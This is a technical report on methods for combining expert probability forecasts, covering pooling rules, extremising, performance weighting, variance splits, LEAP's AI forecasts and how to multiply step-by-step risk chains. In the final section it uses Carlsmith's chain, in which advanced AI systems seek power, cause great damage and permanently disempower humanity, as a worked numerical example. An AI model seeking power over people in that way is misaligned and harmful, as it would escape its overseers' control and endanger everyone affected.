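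The gap may not be a fault, though, because the evidence favoured the expert who said 10%, and perhaps that expert now deserves more weight. If the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise, the expert at 1% would have given it a 10.8% chance of appearing, and the expert at 10% would have given it 18%. Weighting their updated probabilities in that proportion gives a linear pool of 34.4%, the same as pooling before updating. The logarithmic pool is consistent with fixed weights, so it doesn't adjust each expert's weight in light of the evidence.

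No ordinary rule has every desirable property. Martini and Sprenger set out a result that Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner proved independently in the early 1980s. If there are at least three possible outcomes, and the pooled probability of any event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, through the same formula for every event, then the rule must be a linear pool. Even giving experts different weights on different events usually produces probabilities that don't add up correctly. For example, if three specialists each put 40% on the cause they know best, and each has full weight on that cause, the total for the three mutually exclusive causes is 120%.

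Madansky (1964) showed that a linear pool handles shared evidence consistently only if one expert has all the weight. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool handles it consistently. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, then described every rule with this property, including some whose weights vary with the pattern of answers. The median of an odd number of experts is one such rule for yes-or-no questions, because shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and so leaves the same expert in the middle. Lehrer and Wagner proved that when all the experts consider certain events independent, linear pools generally fail to preserve that independence.

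Elkin and Pettigrew also consider rules that return a range instead of a number, so that experts at 20% and 40% yield the interval from 20% to 40%. They find that one such rule satisfies every property on their list. It does so by leaving the disagreement unresolved, so it doesn't help someone who needs a single probability, but it is consistent with the argument for showing the spread.

Most of these theorems matter little for a single isolated yes-or-no question, because there are no other events for the combined probability to be inconsistent with. The choice of rule then depends on where the experts' probabilities came from.

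### Separate evidence and extremising

Averaging can give a probability that is too moderate, as in an example that Elkin and Pettigrew take from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose for a patient, and an equally qualified colleague, asked separately, is 96% sure. Any average of the two figures is below 97%, but an independent second opinion in favour of the same dose should make the first doctor more confident.

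In Mennen's numerical version, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1. The correct pooled probability is therefore 10%, but any average of the two estimates is 25%.

Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to an exponent a greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Here the pooled odds are 1 to 3, and squaring them gives 1 to 9, the correct answer. In general, if n experts start from even odds and hold entirely separate evidence, the correct exponent is n, which turns the geometric mean of their odds back into a product. Dietrich and List call a rule of this type multiplicative pooling. They show that only this kind of rule gives the same result whether one expert learns something privately before pooling or the whole group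 learns it afterwards.

If the two experts had read the same study, the right answer would be 25%, and squaring the odds would count that study twice. Real panels usually fall between these cases, so the odds should be raised to a power between 1 and n, but the experts' answers alone don't determine which power. Discussion rounds like those in Delphi and IDEA weaken the case for extremising because they give the experts much of the same evidence.

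The correction should also push the forecast away from what the experts believed before they saw their separate evidence, which is 50% only by coincidence. If Mennen's two experts had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, each would have found 3 to 1 evidence in favour, and the right answer would be 50%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 10%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

For rare catastrophes, the choice of starting point can matter more than anything else. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a power of about 1.73 for large groups, which gives the best worst-case protection when each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. They worked with estimates of quantities, so applying their figure to log odds is an extrapolation. With that power, a pooled 5% becomes 0.6% when pushed away from 50%, but 15% when pushed away from 1%.

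### What forecasting records show

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremised version did best. In an older experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the two means. All of his probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules give nearly the same results.

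A larger comparison covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Always forecasting the overall rate of "yes" outcomes (36%) would have given a log loss of 0.652 (lower is better).

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.439 |
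| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.418 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.410 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised | 0.112 | 0.355 | 0.399 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.350 | 0.391 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean on every measure, but much of its advantage seems to come from being more extreme. When recent forecasts get more weight, the gap in log loss is 0.022 before extremising and 0.005 after each mean is extremised with its own best power. Weighting recent forecasts more cut the log loss of each mean by at least 0.04, which is more than the gain from switching between the two means.

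The extremised rows make the method look better than it is, because the powers (between 1.5 and 1.6) are the ones that worked best on these same questions. A power of 2.5, tried on a slightly smaller set, had a worse log loss than no extremising. Metaculus forecasters were also very underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would make later forecasts too extreme. One analyst repeatedly chose the power from the previous 100 questions and applied it to new ones. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, this performed almost the same as the plain geometric mean.

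A plausible reason the geometric mean does well on sites like this is that it gives more influence to better-informed forecasters. A reader of Mennen's essay simulated experts who all watch the same developing situation but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a rule that responds strongly to extreme answers gives them more influence. This explanation is much less plausible for a survey about 2100, where an extreme answer may reflect temperament or a particular theory. The Metaculus data also contain only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so we can't use them to test how to treat an expert who says 0.1%.

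### Weighting experts by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each one.

The calibration score measures how well those percentiles match reality. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To get it, the analyst computes

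2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

where N is the number of questions, sⱼ is the share of true values that landed in each of the four ranges, and pⱼ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four ranges scores about 0.62. An expert whose intervals are too narrow, with two more misses at each end (4, 6, 6 and 4), scores about 0.006, roughly a hundredth as much.

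The information score is higher for narrower distributions, measured against a broad background distribution for each question. Without it, an expert could score well by giving very wide ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, and the final answer is a linear pool with those weights. Because calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude and information scores usually don't, one or two experts often end up with nearly all the weight. Cooke's method also has a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions because a single outcome provides little evidence about the accuracy of a stated probability.

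Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the rest. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights did better on the product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because they produced narrower distributions, although their calibration was worse than that of equal weights.

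Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in 2008. Leaving out one seed question at a time, he found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the pool used to answer it. The objection is sound, and the later results are better evidence, but they still come from seed questions rather than the questions the studies were meant to answer. This is the main obstacle to using performance weights for an AI catastrophe, as it is to scoring experts on near-term forecasts.

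### Treating each answer as data

A fully Bayesian analyst doesn't average at all. The analyst starts with a probability of their own, then treats each expert's statement as an observation, like a reading from an instrument:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of these answers if the event is coming) ÷ (probability of these answers if it isn't)

Suppose the analyst starts at 5% and an expert says 20%. The analyst knows from past cases that this expert says "20%" three times as often before events that happen as before events that don't. The odds therefore rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 13.6%. If a second expert with the same record also says 20%, and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 32%. If the second expert always copies the first, it stays at 13.6%. Two experts who both say 20% can therefore justify a figure below or above 20%, depending on their records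 and how their errors are related.

Correlated errors limit how much large panels can improve accuracy. In a simple model where the errors of every pair of experts have correlation r, averaging n experts is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two.

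In principle the Bayesian approach covers every case in this section, and the simpler pools are shortcuts that match it under particular assumptions. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that, when experts start from a common prior, geometric pooling can agree with the Bayesian answer in cases of real interest. Linear pooling was already known to agree with it only in trivial cases. The Bayesian approach is hard to apply because the analyst must estimate how likely each combination of expert answers would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not. Records can inform these estimates for earthquakes, but for an event that has never happened the analyst has to make them up, and the result may reflect the analyst's opinions more than the experts'.

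### Sevilla and Ord on the default rule

In 2021 the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts. He based this mainly on its record in forecasting tournaments, but also on its external Bayesianity and its sensitivity to extreme answers. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the best rule depends on how the pooled probability will be used.

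Ord's main example is a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with unknown probability. One expert puts the probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the sure gain. The geometric mean, 1%, makes it worth 5, less than the sure gain. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001% and the prize rises to 500,000, the geometric mean still makes the gamble worth only 5, so one expert's extreme confidence cancels a thousandfold increase in the prize. Ord finds this absurd when the other expert, equally credible, sees a 10% chance of winning.

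A reader of Mennen's essay offers a case that favours the geometric mean of odds over the arithmetic mean. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket look like an excellent investment, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader replies that the arithmetic mean is better for the same ten numbers when the question is the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. In that example, nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus.

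Ord also gives an example in which neither mean is right. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean about 100. The experts' individual estimates imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Ord averages the lifespans because the decision depends on them. This row-first approach makes sense because each year the institution survives is evidence for the expert who thought it safe, and no single annual probability can capture that.

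His most general point is that finding the right answer depends on knowing how the experts arrived at their numbers. In his example, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. Players A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Anyone holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win. Yet any average of the two estimates is 50%, and extremising doesn't change it.

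Sevilla accepted part of this. He uses the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but keeps the geometric mean for experts who have each weighed all the considerations, including the views of others. He concedes that his case for the geometric mean is partly intuition. He also maintains that an analyst should reach one best probability before considering any particular decision, and needs the spread of estimates mainly to judge how much new information might change that probability. Ord would keep the whole set of estimates and use it in the decision.

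The exception often applies to surveys about AI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptical and concerned groups had final medians of 0.12% and 20%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%. The answers followed weeks of debate, so they look like all-things-considered views, which favours 1.7%. But they also rested on very different views of how AI would develop, which makes them look like rival models and favours 10%. The higher figure seems the better guide to how much to spend on prevention, because the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, and a 50% chance that the concerned group is right is enough to make that probability 10%.

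## Combining whole distributions and separating uncertainty from disagreement

When each expert gives a whole distribution instead of a single probability, an analyst can average the distributions in two ways. The linear pool averages the probabilities the experts give to each range of values. Quantile averaging averages the values the experts give at each probability level. The two resulting distributions have the same mean but can otherwise differ widely.

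### Two economists, two averages

Suppose two economists forecast next year's growth. One expects 0% and the other 4%. Each gives a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so each is about 95% sure that growth will be within two percentage points of their central estimate.

To build the linear pool, the analyst picks a value and averages the probabilities that growth will fall below it. For growth below 2%, the economists say 97.7% and 2.3%, so the pool gives 50%. Repeating this for every value x gives

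F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

where Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the quantity is at most x, and wᵢ is that expert's weight.

For quantile averaging, the analyst picks a probability level instead. The economists' 90th percentiles are 1.28% and 5.28%, so the combined 90th percentile is 3.28%. If Qᵢ(u) is the value below which expert i puts probability u, the rule is

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

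A given quantile lies the same number of standard deviations from the mean in every normal distribution, so averaging the quantiles of normal distributions averages their means and standard deviations. Here the result is another normal distribution, centred on 2.

| | First economist | Second economist | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
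| Peaks | 0% | 4% | Near 0% and 4% | 2% |
| Chance of growth between 1% and 3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 68.3% |
| Chance of growth above 5% | Under 0.001% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 0.13% |

The quantile average puts most of its probability in a range that both economists think unlikely. It also gives growth above 5% only about 1/59 of the probability that the linear pool does. Quantile averaging doesn't help with a single yes-or-no event, because there is no outcome halfway between "happens" and "doesn't happen".

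### Rival theories and noisy readings

The quantile average seems a poor choice here, but it would be reasonable if the economists shared one model and differed only because each had estimated it from a small, noisy sample. The gap between 0 and 4 would then be sampling error, and the middle would be the best guess. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) recommend the linear pool when the differences between forecasts represent real alternatives, and quantile averaging when they are more like sampling error.

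They illustrate the advice with a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. Four models predicted total cases over a year. Two assumed that immunity was permanent, and two assumed that it wore off after 26 weeks on average. If immunity wears off, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or keeps circulating and causes 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept a peak at 1,500 to 2,000 cases. The quantile average moved that peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that was unlikely under either assumption about immunity. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

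The models' forecasts of the worst week depended mostly on their assumed rate of spread. Here quantile averaging did better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. These percentages illustrate the advice more than they test it, because the simulated futures used the models' own assumptions about immunity and, in most cases, one model's exact rate of spread.

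Using the linear pool on noisy readings exaggerates the chance of extreme events and may prompt needlessly drastic action. When experts hold rival theories, quantile averaging understates that chance and may leave a hospital short of beds.

Howerton and colleagues add that forecasts may fall into groups that share assumptions, in which case an analyst may need one method within groups and the other between them. If three of six economists forecast values near 0% and the other three near 4%, the analyst could average quantiles within each group and then combine the two results in a linear pool. But the analyst would need to know which economists belong to which group.

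### The two parts of the variance

A common way to describe disagreement is to split the variance of the linear pool into two parts. Drawing a value from the pool is the same as choosing an expert at random, with probability wᵢ, and then drawing a value X from that expert's distribution. Let mᵢ and vᵢ be expert i's mean and variance, and let m be the mean of the pool. Then

X − m = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

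Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms:

(X − mᵢ)² + 2(X − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m) + (mᵢ − m)²

Over expert i's distribution, the first term averages vᵢ. The second averages zero, because X is as far above mᵢ as below it on average. The third is a constant. Averaging over the experts then gives the variance of the pool:

V = [w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ] + [w₁(m₁ − m)² + … + wₙ(mₙ − m)²]

The first bracket is the experts' average uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. For the two economists, the first is 1 and the second is the average of (0 − 2)² and (4 − 2)², which is 4. They add up to the pool's variance of 5.

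But very different panels can produce the same two numbers. In each of these panels, every expert has a variance of 1:

| Panel | Central estimates | Mean | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Even spread | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One dissenter | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The 80% share of variance that comes from disagreement doesn't, alone, show whether the panel has two schools of thought, a continuous range of opinion or one outlier. A plot of the pooled distribution helps here, because the first panel produces two equal peaks and the second a single broad hump. But two equal camps with normal distributions produce separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If each expert had a standard deviation of 2.5, the two camps would merge into one peak.

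Plotting the central estimates themselves avoids that problem. But answers to one question can't show whether experts who gave similar estimates also agree on other questions. Finding that out requires methods that link each expert's answers across questions.

The split does distinguish between panels that have the same pooled distribution. Suppose every economist thinks that growth is equally likely to follow the 0% forecast or the 4% forecast. The linear pool is then the same two-peaked curve as before, but the split is 5 within and 0 between. These economists all agree that either forecast could be right, whereas each economist in the two-camp panel is confident in one of them.

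### When the linear pool is too wide

The linear pool's variance includes disagreement among the experts, but the pool's mean is not necessarily less accurate when they disagree. Knüppel and Krüger prove in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* that if individual experts state their variances without bias, the linear pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement.

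"Without bias" means that, over many forecasts, an expert's stated variance matches the average squared error of that expert's mean. The proof uses the same algebra as the variance split, with the actual outcome Y in place of the random draw. If D is the disagreement, then for any outcome

average squared error of the experts = (Y − m)² + D

Without bias, the left side equals the average stated variance in the long run, so the expected squared error of the pooled mean is the average stated variance minus the expected value of D. The linear pool's variance is the average stated variance plus D, which on average exceeds that expected squared error by twice the expected disagreement.

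An example adapted from theirs shows where the error comes from. A company's profit is the sum of its two divisions' results and a random shock, all independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One expert knows the first division's result and the other knows the second's. Each correctly reports a variance of 2, because each is missing one division's result and the shock. The average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of only 1.5, because it includes half of each division's result. The linear pool's variance is the 2 that each expert reports plus the variance between their forecasts, which averages 0.5. The total averages 2.5, which is 1 too high.

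In this example, the size of the disagreement also does not help predict the size of the error. The disagreement depends on the difference between the two divisions' results, which is independent of both their sum and the shock, the two quantities that determine the error. A wide gap between the experts is therefore not a sign of an unusually uncertain year.

Knüppel and Krüger suggest a "centred" linear pool, which shifts each expert's distribution to have mean m and then averages the shifted distributions. This removes the disagreement from the variance and halves the bias. In the profit example, the pool's variance is 2, still above 1.5. It outperformed the ordinary linear pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts. For the two economists, though, the centred pool is identical to the quantile average, with a single peak at 2%. The method can improve the variance, but it removes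 any sign that the experts hold rival theories.

All of this assumes that the experts state their variances without bias. If they are overconfident, the extra width may help, and it is exactly right when they understate their variance, on average, by twice the expected disagreement.

The two economists must be overconfident if they regularly disagree this much. Their central estimates are 0 and 4, so the average of their squared errors is (Y − 2)² + 4, which is at least 4 whatever growth (Y) turns out to be, but each stated a variance of only 1. Knüppel and Krüger think the unbiased case is most relevant to statistical models, because fitting such a model usually includes getting its variance right. Human experts forecasting a new technology have no comparable check.

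### Splitting a single probability

The variance split extends to a family of scoring rules called kernel scores, as Krüger (2025), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows. Each of these rules starts with a measure L of the distance between two outcomes. The penalty for a forecast F when the outcome is y is

S(F, y) = E[L(X, y)] − ½E[L(X, X′)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from F, and E means the expected value. If L is the squared distance, the penalty is the squared error of the mean. If L is the absolute distance, it is the continuous ranked probability score, which judges a whole distribution and is the score in the epidemic simulation. If L is 0 when two outcomes match and 1 when they don't, it is the Brier score.

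In each case, the uncertainty of the linear pool equals the experts' average uncertainty plus a disagreement term. Uncertainty here means the penalty that a forecaster expects to receive if the forecast is right. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the split is

p(1 − p) = [w₁p₁(1 − p₁) + … + wₙpₙ(1 − pₙ)] + [w₁(p₁ − p)² + … + wₙ(pₙ − p)²]

where pᵢ is expert i's probability and p is their weighted mean. The two panels from the start of the report both have a total of 0.16. When all ten experts say 20%, the disagreement term is zero. When five say 1% and five say 39%, the total splits into about 0.124 and 0.036.

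The linear pool's Brier score is lower than the experts' average score by the same 0.036, whether the event happens or not. Relative to the experts' averages, disagreement therefore raises the score expected under the pool's own probability and lowers the score it actually receives. If the experts are unbiased about their own scores, the pool's expected score is again too high by twice the disagreement. This also shows why extremising can help when well-calibrated experts hold separate evidence.

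Under log loss, which is not a kernel score, the linear pool's advantage depends on the outcome. For experts at 10% and 50%, the pool's log loss is 0.29 lower than the experts' average if the event happens, but only 0.04 lower if it doesn't.

Krüger applied the split to the probabilities that 21,469 first-time participants in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey gave for ranges of future US inflation. Disagreement made up 41% of the pool's uncertainty when measured with a version of the ranked probability score for ordered categories, and 44% when measured by variance.

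He also combined a forecast based on a survey of professional economists with one from a statistical model. For inflation in the current quarter, disagreement accounted for only 6.5% of the pool's uncertainty on average, but it reached 47% in late 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. In both quarters the professionals had recent news that the model lacked, and they correctly expected lower inflation. A sudden rise in disagreement can therefore come from one forecast using information that the other lacks, in which case averaging the two would be undesirable.

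### What LEAP's split measures

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reports this split between uncertainty and disagreement for forecasts about AI. It sends members five or six forecasting questions about once a month and asks them to explain their answers. Its experts are leading computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists, and the panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

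In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Those who accepted differed somewhat from those first invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences. This barely changed the results, though it couldn't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

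For most numerical questions, each expert gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The organisers fitted a curve to these three values, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit. They then combined the curves in a weighted linear pool and split its variance. Across all these questions, within-expert uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and between-expert disagreement for 51%. The shares varied between questions:

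| Forecast | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3–34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 6.9–46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover, 2030 | 2.4–15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 8.4–53.8% | 48% | 52% |

These figures suggest that the experts are overconfident. When the between-expert share exceeds half, the experts' average squared error must exceed their average stated variance, whatever the outcome. For drug sales in 2030, the error must be at least 1.4 times the variance (59 divided by 41).

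The work-hours question supports the same conclusion. Its pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the experts' variances were unbiased and this much disagreement were typical, the expected squared error of the pooled mean would be 53% minus 47%, or 6%, of the pool's variance. The typical error would then be about five percentage points, which seems far too small for a five-year forecast about a new technology. The linear pool's extra width is therefore easier to defend for LEAP than for a set of well-fitted statistical models, though Murphy and colleagues warn that the linear pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

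The shares themselves may be inaccurate. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the fitted curve alone determines how far out it extends. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, errors in individual curves had little effect on the pooled forecast. But if the beta and gamma curves have thinner tails than the experts' real beliefs, the resulting errors in the shares go in the same direction for most experts and don't cancel. Within-expert uncertainty would then be larger than reported, and the experts less overconfident than they appear.

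The 51% also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the four kinds of expert, so profession explains little of the disagreement. Yet one panellist described a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative analysis. It separates expert disagreement about AI's economic effects by subject, and finds that the disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

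Because LEAP repeats some questions, its data can also show who has changed their mind. In 2025, experts gave an average probability of 32% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. Nine months later the average was 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Every expert might have moved by three points, or one in ten by 30 points with the rest unchanged. Both would change the average by the same amount, so telling them apart requires the individual responses.

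### One solved problem and four pooling rules

One of LEAP's yes-or-no questions has effectively been answered already. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median probability for 2030 was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50%. For 2040 the median was 60%, and the middle half ran from 30% to 81%.

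In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November mathematicians had a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's rules require a report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and a panel of five mathematicians may have to judge whether AI's help was substantial. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute still listed both problems as "active" on 23 November. MathWorld itself lists the Riemann hypothesis as solved and the Navier–Stokes problem as having a proposed solution. The scores below assume that the 2030 question will resolve as "yes".

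Under log loss, the median answer of 20% scores 1.61. An expert at the lower quartile, 10%, scores 2.30, and one at the upper quartile, 50%, scores 0.69. Scoring the pooling rules properly would take all 277 answers, but a three-person panel with answers of 10%, 20% and 50% shows what happens:

| Rule | Pooled probability | Log loss if "yes" | Log loss if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 26.7% | 1.32 | 0.31 |
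| Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| Median | 20.0% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 14.3% | 1.95 | 0.15 |

The arithmetic mean scores best here because it gave the highest probability to an event that happened. If AI had failed to solve a problem by 2030, the ranking would have been reversed. A single outcome always favours the rule that gave it the highest probability, and a rule that gave 100% on every question would have beaten all four. Extremising scores worst here, although it did best on the 899 Metaculus questions.

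Separating the rules would take many more questions. Suppose the arithmetic mean's 26.7% were exactly the right probability for each of a long series of independent questions like this one. Its expected advantage over the median would be 0.013 per question, while the difference on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The expected advantage would reach two standard errors after roughly 660 questions. The 2027 and 2040 versions of LEAP's question add little, because the same proof settles all three.

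The outcome is stronger evidence about individual experts, favouring one who said 50% over one who said 10% by a factor of five. That is a reason to check how the experts who gave high answers did on LEAP's other questions, though it isn't enough to identify a good forecaster. The published medians and quartiles don't allow that check.

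## Estimates built from several steps: combine first or multiply first

Analysts often estimate a complicated risk by splitting it into steps that must all happen. Each expert gives a probability for the first step, then a probability for the second step if the first happens, and so on. The probability of the whole sequence is the product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

This formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. With one expert, the analyst just multiplies the probabilities. With several, the analyst can pool the answers to each step and multiply the pooled figures, or multiply each expert's answers and then pool the products. The product of one expert's answers is called an own-chain estimate.

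### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a well-known chain of this kind. Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, humanity loses control of advanced AI systems and suffers an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

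| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage (over $1 trillion) | 65% | 14% |
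| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. A reader who now considers the first step settled can set it to 100%, which raises the original product to 7.9%.

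### How pooling links the steps

Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance, and another gives each a 90% chance. Neither thinks the first step makes the second more likely. Averaging the experts' estimates first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%.

If the analyst thinks one of the experts has the right model but can't tell which, the correct answer is 41%. The first step is nine times as likely under the second expert's model, so if it happens, the analyst should raise the weight on that expert from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of 82% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), so the probability of both steps is 50% × 82%, or 41%. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25% because it keeps the weights equal after the first step.

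The steps are therefore dependent in the pooled forecast, although each expert considers them independent. This is an example of Lehrer and Wagner's result that linear pools generally do not preserve independence.

For two steps, the gap between the methods is the covariance, which measures how far the experts' answers to the two steps rise and fall together:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

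In this example, each expert's two answers are either both 40 percentage points above the average or both 40 points below it. The covariance is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the difference between 41% and 25%. If one expert had said 10% and then 90%, and the other 90% and then 10%, the covariance would have been −0.16. Multiplying each expert's own answers would have given 9% for both experts, while pooling each step first would still have given 25%.

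### Aida and Bjorn

The gap can be much larger with more steps. In an example from an online debate about AI risk, Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each a 99% chance. Aida's own-chain estimate is one in a million, and Bjorn's is about 94%. An analyst who trusts them equally could report any of these four figures:

| | Multiply first | Pool each step first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
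| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 21% |

With arithmetic means, pooling each step first gives 54.5% for each of the six steps, and the product is 2.6%. If an analyst instead updates the weights after each step happens, the pooled estimates are 54.5% for the first step, 90.8% for the second, 98.1% for the third and about 99% for each of the last three. This raises the product to 47%, because Aida's estimates should get almost no weight once two or three steps have happened.

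With the geometric mean of odds, multiplying first gives the lower figure. At a single step, Bjorn's odds are 99 to 1 and Aida's are 1 to 9. Bjorn's are further from even, so they have more influence, and the pooled probability is 77%. Over the whole chain, Bjorn's odds fall to 16 to 1 and Aida's to about 1 to a million, so hers have more influence. An analyst who replaced the six questions with a single question about the whole chain would move the pooled answer from 21% to 0.4%, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

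The order also matters for real answers to Carlsmith's questions. Nine of the twelve people who reviewed his argument gave a probability for every step. With Carlsmith's own answers, that makes ten complete chains, whose products range from 0.00002% to 44%.

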